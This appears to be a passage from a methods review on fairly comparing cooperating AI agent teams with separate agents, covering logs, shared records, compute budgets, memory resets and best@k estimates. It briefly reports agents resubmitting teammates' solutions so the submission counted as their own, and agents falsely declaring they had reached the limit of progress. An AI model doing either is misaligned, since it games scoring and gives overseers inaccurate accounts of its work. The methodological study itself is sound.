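The last part is a log that the agents cannot change. Wen and colleagues kept theirs outside the sandboxes in case an agent deleted it by accident. For every submission, the log should record at least the agent, the time, the exact code, the score, the tokens used and the *parents* (the earlier submissions it builds on). Without the parents, a reader cannot tell whether ten agents contributed to a team's final result or one agent did all the work.

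*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete log of a run in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with a sandbox and eight GPUs, spent 104 hours training a small, raw language model to follow instructions and solve problems. The agents raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on a development suite of six tasks, and from 9.2 to 48.2 on a held-out suite whose existence was hidden from them. The log holds every request, the full text of every session, every version of the agents' files and notes, and the lineage of every saved model. From the lineage, Zhou and colleagues could tell that every new best model after hour 21 combined training by several agents. The computing platform took back three of the four machines during the run, and each time the agent used its record in the log to resume on a new machine.

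Researchers who experiment on closed models have a further reason to keep everything, because nobody can regenerate the same outputs later. The planned data release for *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) includes the score of every saved snapshot, the result of every hidden test and the token count of every request, so readers can recompute all the figures without running a model. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) adds an easy safeguard by publishing a digital fingerprint of every input file that was supposed to stay fixed, so anyone can check that they have the same files.

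In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), the agents on a team had separate contexts but shared one container. Sharing a container lets agents exchange files easily, but they can also overwrite one another's work and compete for processors. In a task about packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, a team of three shared two processor cores, while each agent working alone had two. The team's best run still won, so the imbalance cannot explain its lead. If the team had lost, it would have been unclear whether communication or the shortage of processors was the cause.

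### Kinds of shared record

Agents read the shared record to find work they can reuse, and the experimenter reads it afterwards to find out whose work led to the result, but a record that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

| Shared record | What agents can reuse | What the experimenter can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Message log | Ideas, warnings and reported scores | Who announced what, and when |
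| Forum | The same, in posts that agents can choose between | Posts and replies, and who opened them if the forum logs this |
| Shared best program | The best code so far | Each change of leader, but not the failed attempts |
| Git history | Any earlier version, including failures | The exact code and stated parents of every version |
| Preprint server | Finished reports and their conclusions | Citations between reports, but few of the steps behind them |

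Agents in Park and colleagues' study posted timestamped findings to message logs shared with the whole team. During the packing task, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to put the team well ahead. The prompt told agents to record what they adopted from others, but the log contained only what they chose to write down, so Park and colleagues had to go through the run's full traces, with help from another model, to reconstruct how the idea had spread.

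Message logs also become harder to read as the team grows. If each agent sends one message to all the others, *N* agents produce *N*(*N* − 1) deliveries, which is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. *s³* (2026) points out that each agent's allowance for reading these messages stays the same.

A forum reduces how much agents have to read because they can choose which posts to open. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a forum and assigned no roles. Most posts reported what an agent had tried and how it scored. From the first hour, agents tagged these posts with words such as WIN and FAIL, which made them quick to scan.

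How agents search the record also matters. Wen and colleagues tried a database with keyword search, a remote search service, and copying all findings into every agent's sandbox. Copying worked best because agents came across useful findings they would not have known to search for. Wen and colleagues saw this in development runs and did not test it at full scale.

Agents that share their best program pass on working code instead of a description. In Park and colleagues' teams, an agent was supposed to lock the shared file, check that its own version still beat the current best, and only then replace the file. The software did not enforce these steps, so the file was safe only if agents followed the instructions.

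Git, which programmers use to keep every past version of a project, also preserves the alternatives. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls a robot and starts from the same training code. The agents use Git to copy or merge one another's successful recipes. Agents on AgentRxiv, a preprint server built for them, share finished reports instead.

Experimenters can also restrict when agents share. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel workers that exchange short conclusions only at the start and end of a research cycle, and keep their programs and logs in separate folders. This restriction probably slows the spread of a good idea, but the experimenter knows exactly when information could have passed between workers.

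### The Agora run

In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a shared record on Git and let 13 agents use it for nearly 12 days. The agents had to fill in the weights of a language model without training it. They could inspect and run 141 trained "donor" models, but none had the target model's design or dimensions. The rules banned training text and gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. The score was bits per byte on 200 fixed texts. The target scored 3.39 with random weights, and a conventionally trained GPT-2 model of about the same size scores about 1.0.

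The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. A two-page brief gave them the rules, but nobody assigned them tasks. Each agent first ran a command that summarised the record. It then picked an earlier contribution to start from, made one change, measured the result, and published the code with a description and score. When a session ended, a launcher started a new one.

Contributions form a graph, where a link between two means that the later one builds on the earlier one. They can be experimental results, untested hypotheses, insights or attempts to reproduce someone else's result. Each contribution has an evidence score based on follow-up work by other accounts. A result or insight that builds on it adds 5 points, a successful reproduction adds 20, a partial one adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 20. An account's own follow-up work adds nothing, so an agent cannot raise its score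 by building on its own contributions.

The agents published 1,703 contributions and brought the score down to 1.899, which closed 62% of the gap to the trained GPT-2. The first 18 scored contributions produced about 98% of the total improvement, and the other 1,106 lowered the score by another 0.03. The first scored attempt copied pieces of other models' weights and got 4.68, worse than random. Half an hour later the same account reached 2.52 by reproducing how often GPT-2 predicts each token. Within six hours, three accounts had extended this to pairs of neighbouring tokens and reached 1.93.

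Agents used one another's work. The best method's ancestry contains 145 contributions from 15 accounts, and 115 of its 144 links connect different accounts. Of the 232 contributions that set a new best score, 194 drew follow-up work from another account within six hours.

The evidence that this reuse made the agents more productive is much weaker. A few agents made nearly all the progress in the first hours, so a handful of agents working separately might have got almost as far. The agents also chose every component of the method using the same 200 texts, so some of the last 0.03 may be adaptive overfitting. The final improvement was 0.0000003, far less than the difference between running the same code on two types of GPU. Agents posted 165 reproductions and reported no failures, but there would be no record of attempts they didn't post. Rerunning the code on the same texts also could not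 have revealed overfitting.

Zhang, Zou and colleagues say that measuring the effect on discovery per unit of compute would require a matched comparison, which the run did not include.

### Counting the ideas a team pursues

A large record can contain very few ideas. To detect this, Agora's server uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups contributions whose lists are close enough. If a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of the contributions falls into group *i*, the effective number of ideas is

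$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. Suppose a team has published 100 contributions in four groups. If each group has 25, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective number is 4. If one group has 70 and the others have 10 each, the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$$

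and the effective number is *e*<sup>0.94</sup>, or about 2.6. With 97 in one group and one in each of the others, it falls to about 1.2. There are four groups in all three cases, but in the last one the team is doing little more than refining a single idea.

The result depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same idea. Many Agora descriptions included exact scores, which made near-identical experiments look different. At the default similarity threshold of 0.90, the largest group would have held about 8% of the activity. Zhang, Zou and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, which raised its share to more than a third. Two teams' numbers are therefore comparable only if the experimenter uses the same threshold for both, preferably one chosen before the run.

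Counting contributions can also mislead when some agents post much more than others. If one agent publishes 90 small variations while nine others each pursue something different, the effective number is low even though the team is exploring widely. Wen and colleagues counted agents instead. At each step, they had Claude assign every agent's current idea to one of 11 families of methods, then computed the entropy of the agents' distribution across families. They measured entropy in bits, so the effective number is 2 raised to the entropy. For example, 2 bits correspond to four equally popular families.

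With no assigned directions, their nine agents quickly converged on a few families. When each agent started with a different, loosely worded direction, the agents' work stayed varied for longer and the scores improved faster and further. The four agents in Athanor also converged early. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked solutions as their main source of training data, and it made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture.

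### What agents carry forward

Agents can also get stuck on their own past work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (October 2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues tested whether clearing the agents' memory helps. They ran teams of four DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents that could see one another's programs and scores. Three times during a run, the software ended every agent's session and removed all earlier programs, scores and feedback from its workspace. Each agent then started again with an empty context, the original instructions, and the team's best program so far and its score.

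The two comparison set-ups were a single agent and four separate agents, with each agent keeping one session throughout. All three set-ups had the same budget, $20 or $40 a run depending on the task. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Better if | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | Higher | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
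| Code for a simulated chip (clock cycles) | Lower | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (points out of 100) | Higher | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Small language model (bits per byte) | Lower | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The team beat the separate agents by 1.9% to 15%, and by 10% on average. Unlike the separate agents, the team could communicate and also forgot, and the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

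A second experiment, on the programming contest only, comes closer to separating them. Tan and colleagues took runs that had stopped improving and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either in the same session or after forgetting. Continuing in the same session improved the best score by 1.6% for a single agent, 1.9% for four separate agents and 1.4% for a team. Forgetting improved it by 4.5%, 7.0% and 9.2% respectively, and cost much less because the model had less text to process at each step.

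The team gained most, but it started from a lower score, 951,931 against 984,380 for the separate agents. Applying the average gains to those starting scores gives about 1,040,000 for the team and 1,053,000 for the separate agents, so the separate agents finished slightly ahead. The difference between them means little, because each condition had three repeats and gains varied by several percentage points. There is good evidence that forgetting helps on this task, but hardly any evidence that it helps teams more than separate agents.

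The transcripts suggest why it helps. As sessions grew longer, agents made smaller changes and reasoned less before making them. Before the first reset, the team's typical edit in the programming contest shrank from about 150 lines to 30. On the chip task, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced no new program, nearly always because the agent had declared further progress impossible. One agent wrote that it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles but later got to 1,644, while the teams averaged 1,097.

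Memory is therefore part of the set-up, and an experimenter has to keep it the same for the team and the separate agents. If the team gets fresh sessions, the separate agents should get them at the same intervals, each restarting from its own best program. Clearing the agents' memory need not destroy evidence, because the software can store the old sessions where agents cannot see them, as Tan and colleagues' software did.

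### Faults that spoil a comparison

Agents set up to be separate sometimes still share information. Eight of the Agora workers ran on one machine and could list one another's running programs. In several contributions, including the final winner, the worker mentions choosing an experiment after seeing what a neighbour was running. In a team, this leaves some influences out of the graph. It would be worse among agents meant to be independent, because shared information would raise best@k and make the coordination gain look too small. One way to check for such sharing is to put a unique phrase in each agent's files and search the other agents' logs for it afterwards.

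Prompts are harder to match, because a team needs some instructions about its shared record. Park and colleagues' prompt for team members explained how to share findings, but it also told them to test every attempt, to try to disprove the leading idea, and never to stop while time remained. Separate agents could follow those last three instructions too. Tan and colleagues' single agents wasted a lot of money after declaring themselves finished, so an instruction never to stop could produce a sizeable gain without any communication. Separate agents should get the same prompt as team members, minus the parts about teammates. Tan and colleagues nearly did this, as their message to team members differed only in lines pointing to the other agents' work.

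According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, each of the nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had a slightly different prompt to keep them from pursuing near-identical ideas. A fair control group would get the same nine prompts, because otherwise the team would get credit for variety that the experimenters had supplied.

The rules for the final submission can also differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Park and colleagues graded one shared result from each pair of communicating agents, but counted the better of two results from each pair of separate agents. The communicating pairs solved 60.7% of tasks and the separate pairs 62.4%. The communicating pairs' slightly lower score could come from their communication or from having only one result to grade.

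The record sometimes changes with team size. In Wang and colleagues' teams of 64 and 100 agents, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so any difference between these teams and smaller ones could be partly due to the index.

People can also change the experiment while it is running. Six days into the Agora run, after progress had stalled, Zhang, Zou and colleagues added the summaries of idea groups to the server. That evening they gave eight of the workers a new prompt telling them to look beyond the largest group if it held more than 30% of the activity. The next day, 86% of those workers' descriptions mentioned the new summaries or suggestions, compared with under 1% before. Within hours, agents improved the best score by using a part of the target model that the leading method left idle. It is impossible to tell from the record whether the summaries or the prompt led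 to the improvement. Zhang, Zou and colleagues also ran three agent sessions by hand, and in one of them the agent made a small adjustment that the winning method builds on.

Even a message about the rules can affect how agents behave. The Athanor agents got no research advice, but at hour 15.8 they learned that the result would count the team's submission, which may have given them more reason to help one another.

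Human involvement went much further in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that produced the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent. The proof is a real result, but the run does not show how much the agents' own cooperation contributed to it. If an intervention is unavoidable, the experimenter should log its time and exact wording and give the control group the same intervention.

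Lost records can make a fair comparison impossible later. Two gaps in Agora's records are fairly easy to repair. Its searchable index omits 45 contributions that are still in the Git history, and the recorded ancestry of the winning method lacks the earliest steps because agents did not list them as parents. But the run left no scorer logs, no fixed versions of the donor models or test texts, and no separate log of human interventions. It also left no record of which models and prompts five of the 13 workers used, so nobody can now build a control group that matches them.

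## Fixing the compute budget

Even if a control group has the right model and prompts, the comparison is unfair if it gets fewer resources than the collective. A collective uses at least six resources, and experimenters can rarely hold all six equal, so they have to choose which to match.

*Tokens* measure how much text the language model reads and writes. *Agent-hours* are the agents' combined working time, and *elapsed time* is the clock time from the start of the run to its end. *Experiment hardware* is the GPUs and other processors that run the agents' experiments, not the chips that run the language model, and is usually measured in GPU-hours. *Scorer calls* are submissions that return a score. *Money* is the total cost of the other resources at a given set of prices.

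| Resource | Question it answers when held equal | What it can hide when left free |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Who gets more out of the same amount of model work? | A group that wins by reading and writing more |
| Agent-hours | Should agents cooperate or work separately for the same time? | Extra attempts |
| Elapsed time | How far can each group get by a deadline? | A good result that took weeks |
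| Experiment hardware | Who chooses better experiments? | A group that wins by running more of them |
| Scorer calls | Who learns more from the same feedback? | Overfitting to the development score |
| Money | What should a buyer choose at today's prices? | A small gain at many times the cost |

Elapsed time is the easiest to fix, but nearly everything else can still vary. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 1 to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild a program that they could run but not read. When the program was pandoc, a document converter, the rebuilt version passed 33.9% of the tests with one agent, 50.9% with 128 agents, and 55.1% with 1,024. The largest group is therefore the best choice for someone with a six-hour deadline and no spending limit.

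But the groups did very different amounts of work. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that, which comes to about 700 agent-hours for the group of 128 and 4,800 for the group of 1,024. The last 4.1 points therefore took about 4,100 more agent-hours. Zhan and colleagues report neither tokens nor cost, so readers cannot work out what those points cost.

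Runs with equal agent-hours can use different numbers of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' 12-hour runs, an agent on a team used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as an agent working alone, depending on the task.

Scorer calls matter most when feedback is scarce. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents had to locate the source of a groundwater contamination, and each could submit an answer every two minutes. Over 12 hours, a lone agent could make 360 submissions, while a team of ten or ten separate agents could make 3,600. Comparing the team with the ten separate agents was therefore fair, but comparing it with the lone agent would mix the effect of cooperation with the effect of ten times the feedback. In 61% of the teams on this task, agents habitually wasted calls by resubmitting a teammate's solution so that it counted as their own, which taught the team nothing.

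### Equal per agent or equal in total

"The same budget" can mean the same for each agent or the same for the whole group. Suppose the standard budget is ten agent-hours:

| Set-up | Equal per agent | Equal total of 50 | Equal total of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 5 independent agents | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Team of 5 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

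The team and the five independent agents match in every column, so the difference between their results is always a coordination gain (or loss). The comparison with the lone agent changes from column to column. When budgets are equal per agent, the team has five times as much compute as the lone agent. With a total of 50, the experiment tests whether a large budget is better used by one agent or by five, and with a total of 10 it tests whether a small budget is worth dividing. A team can easily win with a total of 50 and lose with a total of 10. With either total, the lone agent takes five times as long as the team.

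There is a theoretical reason to expect a lone agent to do well when totals are equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If *Y* depends on *X*, and a message *Z* depends only on *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. An agent that reads a colleague's summary cannot know more about the original problem than the colleague did, and may know less. In experiments with three families of models and equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require combining several facts.

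The argument is convincing for a question that fits into one agent's context, but much weaker for research, where a week of work exceeds that context and every experiment adds information that was not in the original problem.

A total budget also needs a rule for dividing it. The simplest is to give every agent a fixed share, but then one agent may run out while another has plenty left. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, instead used a shared ledger when comparing a single customer-service agent with an orchestrated team of three. Each call to the model had to reserve tokens from the team's ledger before it ran, and when the ledger was nearly empty the software prompted the team to finish. The limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation.

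Even this generous limit could decide the result. In one setting the single agent succeeded in 91% of conversations and the team in 11%. The team ran out of tokens in 68% of its conversations and succeeded in none of those. Yang and Shi therefore ran some comparisons without a limit. In two other settings, where the team had lost by 13 and 22 points, it then at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The limit was not the only problem, at least in those two settings. The team's planner also could not see the definitions of the tools it was giving orders about, and because of this design fault the result is only weak evidence about teams in general. Yang and Shi's method of running the team with and without the limit, and counting running out of budget separately from other failures, is worth copying.

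### Dividing one agent's budget

Park and colleagues tested both a large and a small total budget of actions on two games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid puzzles that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, and each game has at least six levels. An action is a move that changes the game, so thinking and exchanging messages don't count. On each level, an agent normally gets five times as many actions as the human baseline.

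All agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often each set-up finished the whole game. Budgets are given as multiples of one agent's normal allowance.

| Set-up | Budget per agent | Total budget | SB26 | LP85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of five | 1 | 5 | 15% | 65% |
| Best of five separate agents | 1 | 5 | about 8% | 0% |
| One agent with a larger budget | 5 | 5 | 0% | At most 10% |
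| One agent | 1 | 1 | about 2% | 0% |
| Team of five dividing one budget | 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

When each member had a full budget, the team did best on both games. The evidence is strong on LP85, where 13 of 20 teams finished the game and none of 64 separate agents did. It is weak on SB26, where only three of 20 teams (15%) succeeded, compared with one of 64 separate agents, which works out to 8% for the best of five. Giving one agent all five budgets did not help it much on either game, so the team's advantage did not come simply from having more total actions.

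When five agents divided one agent's budget, the advantage disappeared. No team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a single agent with the same total budget got further on both. Each member's share, one-fifth of the normal allowance, equaled the human baseline, so each had to learn an unfamiliar game in no more moves than a person needs to play it. Members could tell one another what they had learned, but each had to clear every level itself. Research agents can often share a complete working program as well as advice, so dividing a small budget may hurt them less.

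Park and colleagues chose these two games because communication had helped on them, so the size of the team's lead is not typical. Matching the number of actions also did not match the number of tokens. Over all 25 games, teams of five wrote about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five separate agents. Some of the excess arose because agents that get further have more levels to play.

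At regular intervals, a team member that was ahead also had to wait for its slowest teammate to catch up. Waiting used up no actions, and agents could exchange notes during the pause. Separate agents had no pauses, so part of the team's lead may come from the timing that the software imposed.

### The early cost of coordinating

A team starts slowly because its members have to agree on who tries what and write up their results, in addition to reading. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents were ahead of the team until each agent had written about 400,000 output tokens.

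Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in a task where agents had to fit a program that recognises handwritten digits into as few bytes as possible. During the first half hour, the best of four separate agents got below 15,000 bytes while the team of four was still near 75,000. The team caught up after about an hour and 100,000 output tokens, and it had the smaller program at the end of the 96-hour run. They tested only one team, so another might take much more or much less than an hour to catch up.

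On the task of packing irregular shapes, the best team in the three-hour runs pulled ahead after 1.6 hours. In the runs of up to 72 hours, the best teams took a lasting lead after about two hours with one model and four with another.

Large groups can take longer to start. Zhan and colleagues staggered the start to keep agents from claiming the same work, so the last of the 1,024 agents began an hour and 45 minutes into the six-hour run. Forty-five minutes before the end, all agents received a message to stop adding features and merge what they had. The last agents to start therefore had about three and a half hours for new work.

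Communication also takes up a growing share of the budget as a group gets larger. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested groups of up to nine, found that the overhead grew faster than the number of agents. Averages per agent can hide this. In the software-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising. For example, eight agents that each use half as many tokens as a lone agent use four times as many in total.

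### A comparison with fixed training time

For research tasks, experimenters often fix the time each experiment may take. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, did this with a version of Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which agents edit the code that trains a small language model. Each training job lasted 300 or 600 seconds on the same single GPU, an Nvidia RTX 3090. The study compared three ways of organising the work:

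- A single agent ran the usual autoresearch loop, with one change per round.
- Three parallel *subagents* each proposed a change without seeing the others' proposals for that round. If more than one change helped, a coordinator tried to combine them, and the combination had to beat the best individual change.
- An expert team had one specialist each for architecture, training schedule and efficiency. They edited the same code in turn, six turns a round, before training it once. If the code crashed, an engineer agent tried to repair it.

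All three kept a written record of what had worked and failed in earlier rounds. With 300-second jobs, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the expert team found three. The single agent improved at first but soon levelled off.

The subagents mostly made small adjustments to one setting at a time. Over many rounds, they kept shrinking the same part of the network, from four times its base width to 0.75 times. The experts, by contrast, changed the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table together in one round. But the experts edited one file in turn, which introduced more errors, and their code crashed more often than the subagents' code.

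The subagents found seven improvements and the expert team found three, but their budgets were equal only per training job. A subagent round could include four jobs, three for the individual changes and one for the combination, while an expert round normally included one. Over 50 rounds, the subagents could use up to 200 jobs and 16.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 50 jobs and 4.2 GPU-hours for the experts. If the subagents used all 200 jobs, they found one improvement per 29 jobs, while the experts found one per 17. This comparison is slightly unfair to the subagents because the rules allowed them only one accepted change per round. Even so, the ranking could reverse at equal GPU-hours.

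Shen and colleagues also excluded the language model's running time, checking and debugging from the budget. That favours the experts, who took six turns of model work to prepare each job. The coordinator and the engineer ran on GLM-4.7, which the single agent did not use. With counts as low as seven and three, a second run might also give a different result. The study gives good evidence about how each kind of group searches, but it is not enough to show which is more efficient.

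### When agents queue for GPUs

Shen and colleagues' subagents proposed changes in parallel but had to train them one after another. The same happens on a larger scale whenever a group has more agents than GPUs. Suppose an agent needs *p* hours to prepare an experiment and the experiment then occupies one GPU for *r* hours. If each agent waits for its result before preparing the next experiment, *k* agents with *g* GPUs can complete at most

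$$\min\left(\frac{k}{p+r},\ \frac{g}{r}\right)$$

experiments per hour. Extra agents stop adding experiments once *k* reaches *g*(1 + *p*/*r*). With eight GPUs, ten minutes of preparation and one-hour experiments, that happens at just over nine agents. With five-minute experiments it happens at 24.

If 100 agents share the eight GPUs for 12 hours, they can run 96 one-hour experiments, about as many as ten agents could. The test then measures how well the group chooses its experiments, which can be useful to know because real laboratories are also short of GPUs. It doesn't measure the value of parallel labour, which would require adding hardware along with agents.

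A shortage of GPUs also changes which control group is fair. If a hundred separate agents split 96 experiments, they would get less than one each, so none could build on its own results. A team could build on all 96 and would probably win by a wide margin. Ten separate agents with nine or ten experiments each would be a much stronger control on the same hardware.

Giving every agent its own hardware quickly gets expensive. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents wrote fast programs for an H100 GPU, and each agent had its own H100 for testing. A team of 100 therefore used 100 H100s, plus 40 H200s to run the language model, all for the same 12 hours. A hundred agents working separately need as many GPU-hours, but they can run in batches on fewer GPUs. The amount of hardware needed at once is one reason Wang and colleagues ran very large teams on only four of their 12 tasks.

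A lone agent poses the opposite problem, because it may be unable to use all the compute it is given. *AIRA_2* (2026) estimates that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Giving it five GPUs instead of one would not change this unless it ran experiments in parallel, which agents do not always do well. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent allowed to start several training jobs at once spent its time on coordination failures and did worse than when it ran them in sequence. In one run it launched three jobs whose logs stayed empty, and it scored zero. An experimenter who gives a lone agent five GPUs should check how many it kept busy.

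### Reading, cached tokens and prices

Most of the tokens an agent uses are ones it reads, because the model processes its whole context again before each step, including old messages. In a pilot study, Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. In another run with a model that reasons at length, the ratio was 17 to 1.

These rereadings make up much of the cost of a shared record. Suppose an agent writes a 500-token post, nine teammates open it, and each takes 200 more steps with the post in its context. The model reads 500 × 9 × 200 = 900,000 tokens as a result. At the prices Wang and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Sol ($20 per million tokens written and $4 per million read), writing the post costs one cent and reading it costs $3.60.

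In practice, most of that reading is cheaper. If the beginning of a context has not changed since the last step, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations, and it charges less for these *cached* tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol the cached price is $0.40 per million, which cuts the cost of reading the post to about 36 cents. Yang and Shi calculated that ignoring the discount would have overstated the cost of one of their agents by 42%. If the software inserts new posts at the top of the context, everything after them changes and the discount is lost.

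No way of counting tokens for a budget is perfect. Yang and Shi limited only the tokens that agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another, because a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for repeated prompts. But cooperating agents also use compute to read each other's work, and in a research team with a busy forum they read a lot. A budget in money at fixed prices, like the $20 or $40 per run in Tan and colleagues' study of forgetting, is a reasonable compromise because it counts reading at roughly what it costs.

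A compute budget fixed in dollars buys different amounts of compute as prices change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, and records both tokens and dollars. For each benchmark, it plots a *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that give the best accuracy for the tokens or dollars they use. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but in only one when measured by dollars, because its tokens were expensive. The price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release. A ranking by cost can therefore be out of date within months, even if every run was sound. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and made it easy to recalculate with new ones.

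Models that researchers run on their own machines have no obvious price. Wang and colleagues charged each agent an equal share of the cost of the GPUs that served the model, which was $18.16 for most 12-hour runs, whatever the agent did. Charging by the token instead gave prices from $4 to $29. The choice affected their equal-price comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the smaller model's teams did better on four of eight tasks when charged by GPU time and on six when charged by the token. Charging by GPU time also favours teams over separate agents, because it adds nothing for the extra reading that team members do.

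Elapsed time can be just as hard to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings are unreliable because they ran many agents at once, and providers limit how many requests a customer can make. A team of 100 agents may be slow only because it is waiting for the provider. Wang and colleagues avoided these limits by running the model themselves, with about ten agents on every four GPUs.

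### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the comparison under a different budget from the one the experimenter chose. That takes the following records, for the control group as well as the team:

- the budget per agent and in total, and which of the two the experimenter held equal
- the start and stop time of every agent, including time spent waiting for teammates, GPUs or the model's provider
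- tokens written, including hidden reasoning, with tokens read at full price and cached tokens counted separately
- the exact model, its provider and its reasoning setting for every agent, including coordinators and repair agents
- the type and number of GPUs and processors, whether agents shared them, and the GPU-hours they actually used
- the number of experiments each group started, finished and lost to crashes
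- the limit on scorer calls and the number each agent made
- the cost in money, with the price list and its date
- the number of agents that ran out of budget, and how the experimenter scored their work
- the best score so far at regular intervals, against both elapsed time and total tokens
- anything left out of the budget, such as debugging, failed runs or the machines that ran the scorer

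## Separating the gain from cooperation from the gain from extra attempts

To measure what cooperation adds, an experimenter first has to estimate best@k, the best result that the same number of agents would have reached working separately.

### Why extra attempts help

Extra attempts help because the scores of separate runs vary, and the more they vary, the higher the best one is likely to be. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *k* agents is

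$$\text{best@}k = \mu + \sigma a_k$$

where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one agent, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first nine extra agents therefore add about one and a half standard deviations, and the next 90 add only about one more.

Wang and colleagues ran about 100 separate agents on each of their 12 tasks, enough to check the formula. On Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula gives 70.3 for the best of ten agents, and the measured value was 69.1.

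The average team of ten scored 79.0 on the same task. It beat the average lone agent by 26.9 points, of which 17.0 came from extra attempts and 9.9 from cooperation. Comparing the team only with a lone agent would have made the gain from cooperation look nearly three times as large as it was.

On eight of the 12 tasks, one team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents. The best of ten is hardest to beat when separate agents' scores vary a lot. On Kimi-Linear Decode, a task to speed up part of a language model, separate agents averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If their scores were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, the best of ten would be about 1.8. Teams averaged 1.33, which is nearly twice the average for a separate agent but probably lower than the best of ten.

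### Estimating best@k

Running *k* separate agents once and taking the best result gives a noisy estimate. It is better to run a larger pool of *n* agents and average the best results from every possible group of *k*.

For a task that agents either pass or fail, suppose *s* of the *n* agents pass. A group fails only if all its members come from the *n* − *s* agents that failed, so

$$\text{best@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

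where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games that Park and colleagues used, 6 of 64 separate agents finished. There are 41,664 possible groups of three, and 30,856 of them contain no successful agent. Best@3 is therefore 1 − 30,856/41,664, or 25.9%.

For a continuous score, sort the runs from worst to best as *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>n</sub>*. The average maximum over all groups of *k* is

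$$\text{best@}k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}v_i$$

Each run is weighted by the number of groups of *k* runs in which it ranks highest, with the other *k* − 1 members all below it. Wang and colleagues give the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Best@1 is the mean, 5.4. For Best@2, the 9 ranks highest in four of the ten possible pairs, the 7 in three, the 5 in two and the 4 in one, so the result is (4×9 + 3×7 + 2×5 + 1×4)/10 = 7.1. Best@5 is the highest score, 9.

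The last of these numbers, best@5, is much less reliable than the others. A pool of five runs contains only one group of five, so best@5 is simply the score of the best run. The pool should be several times larger than *k*.

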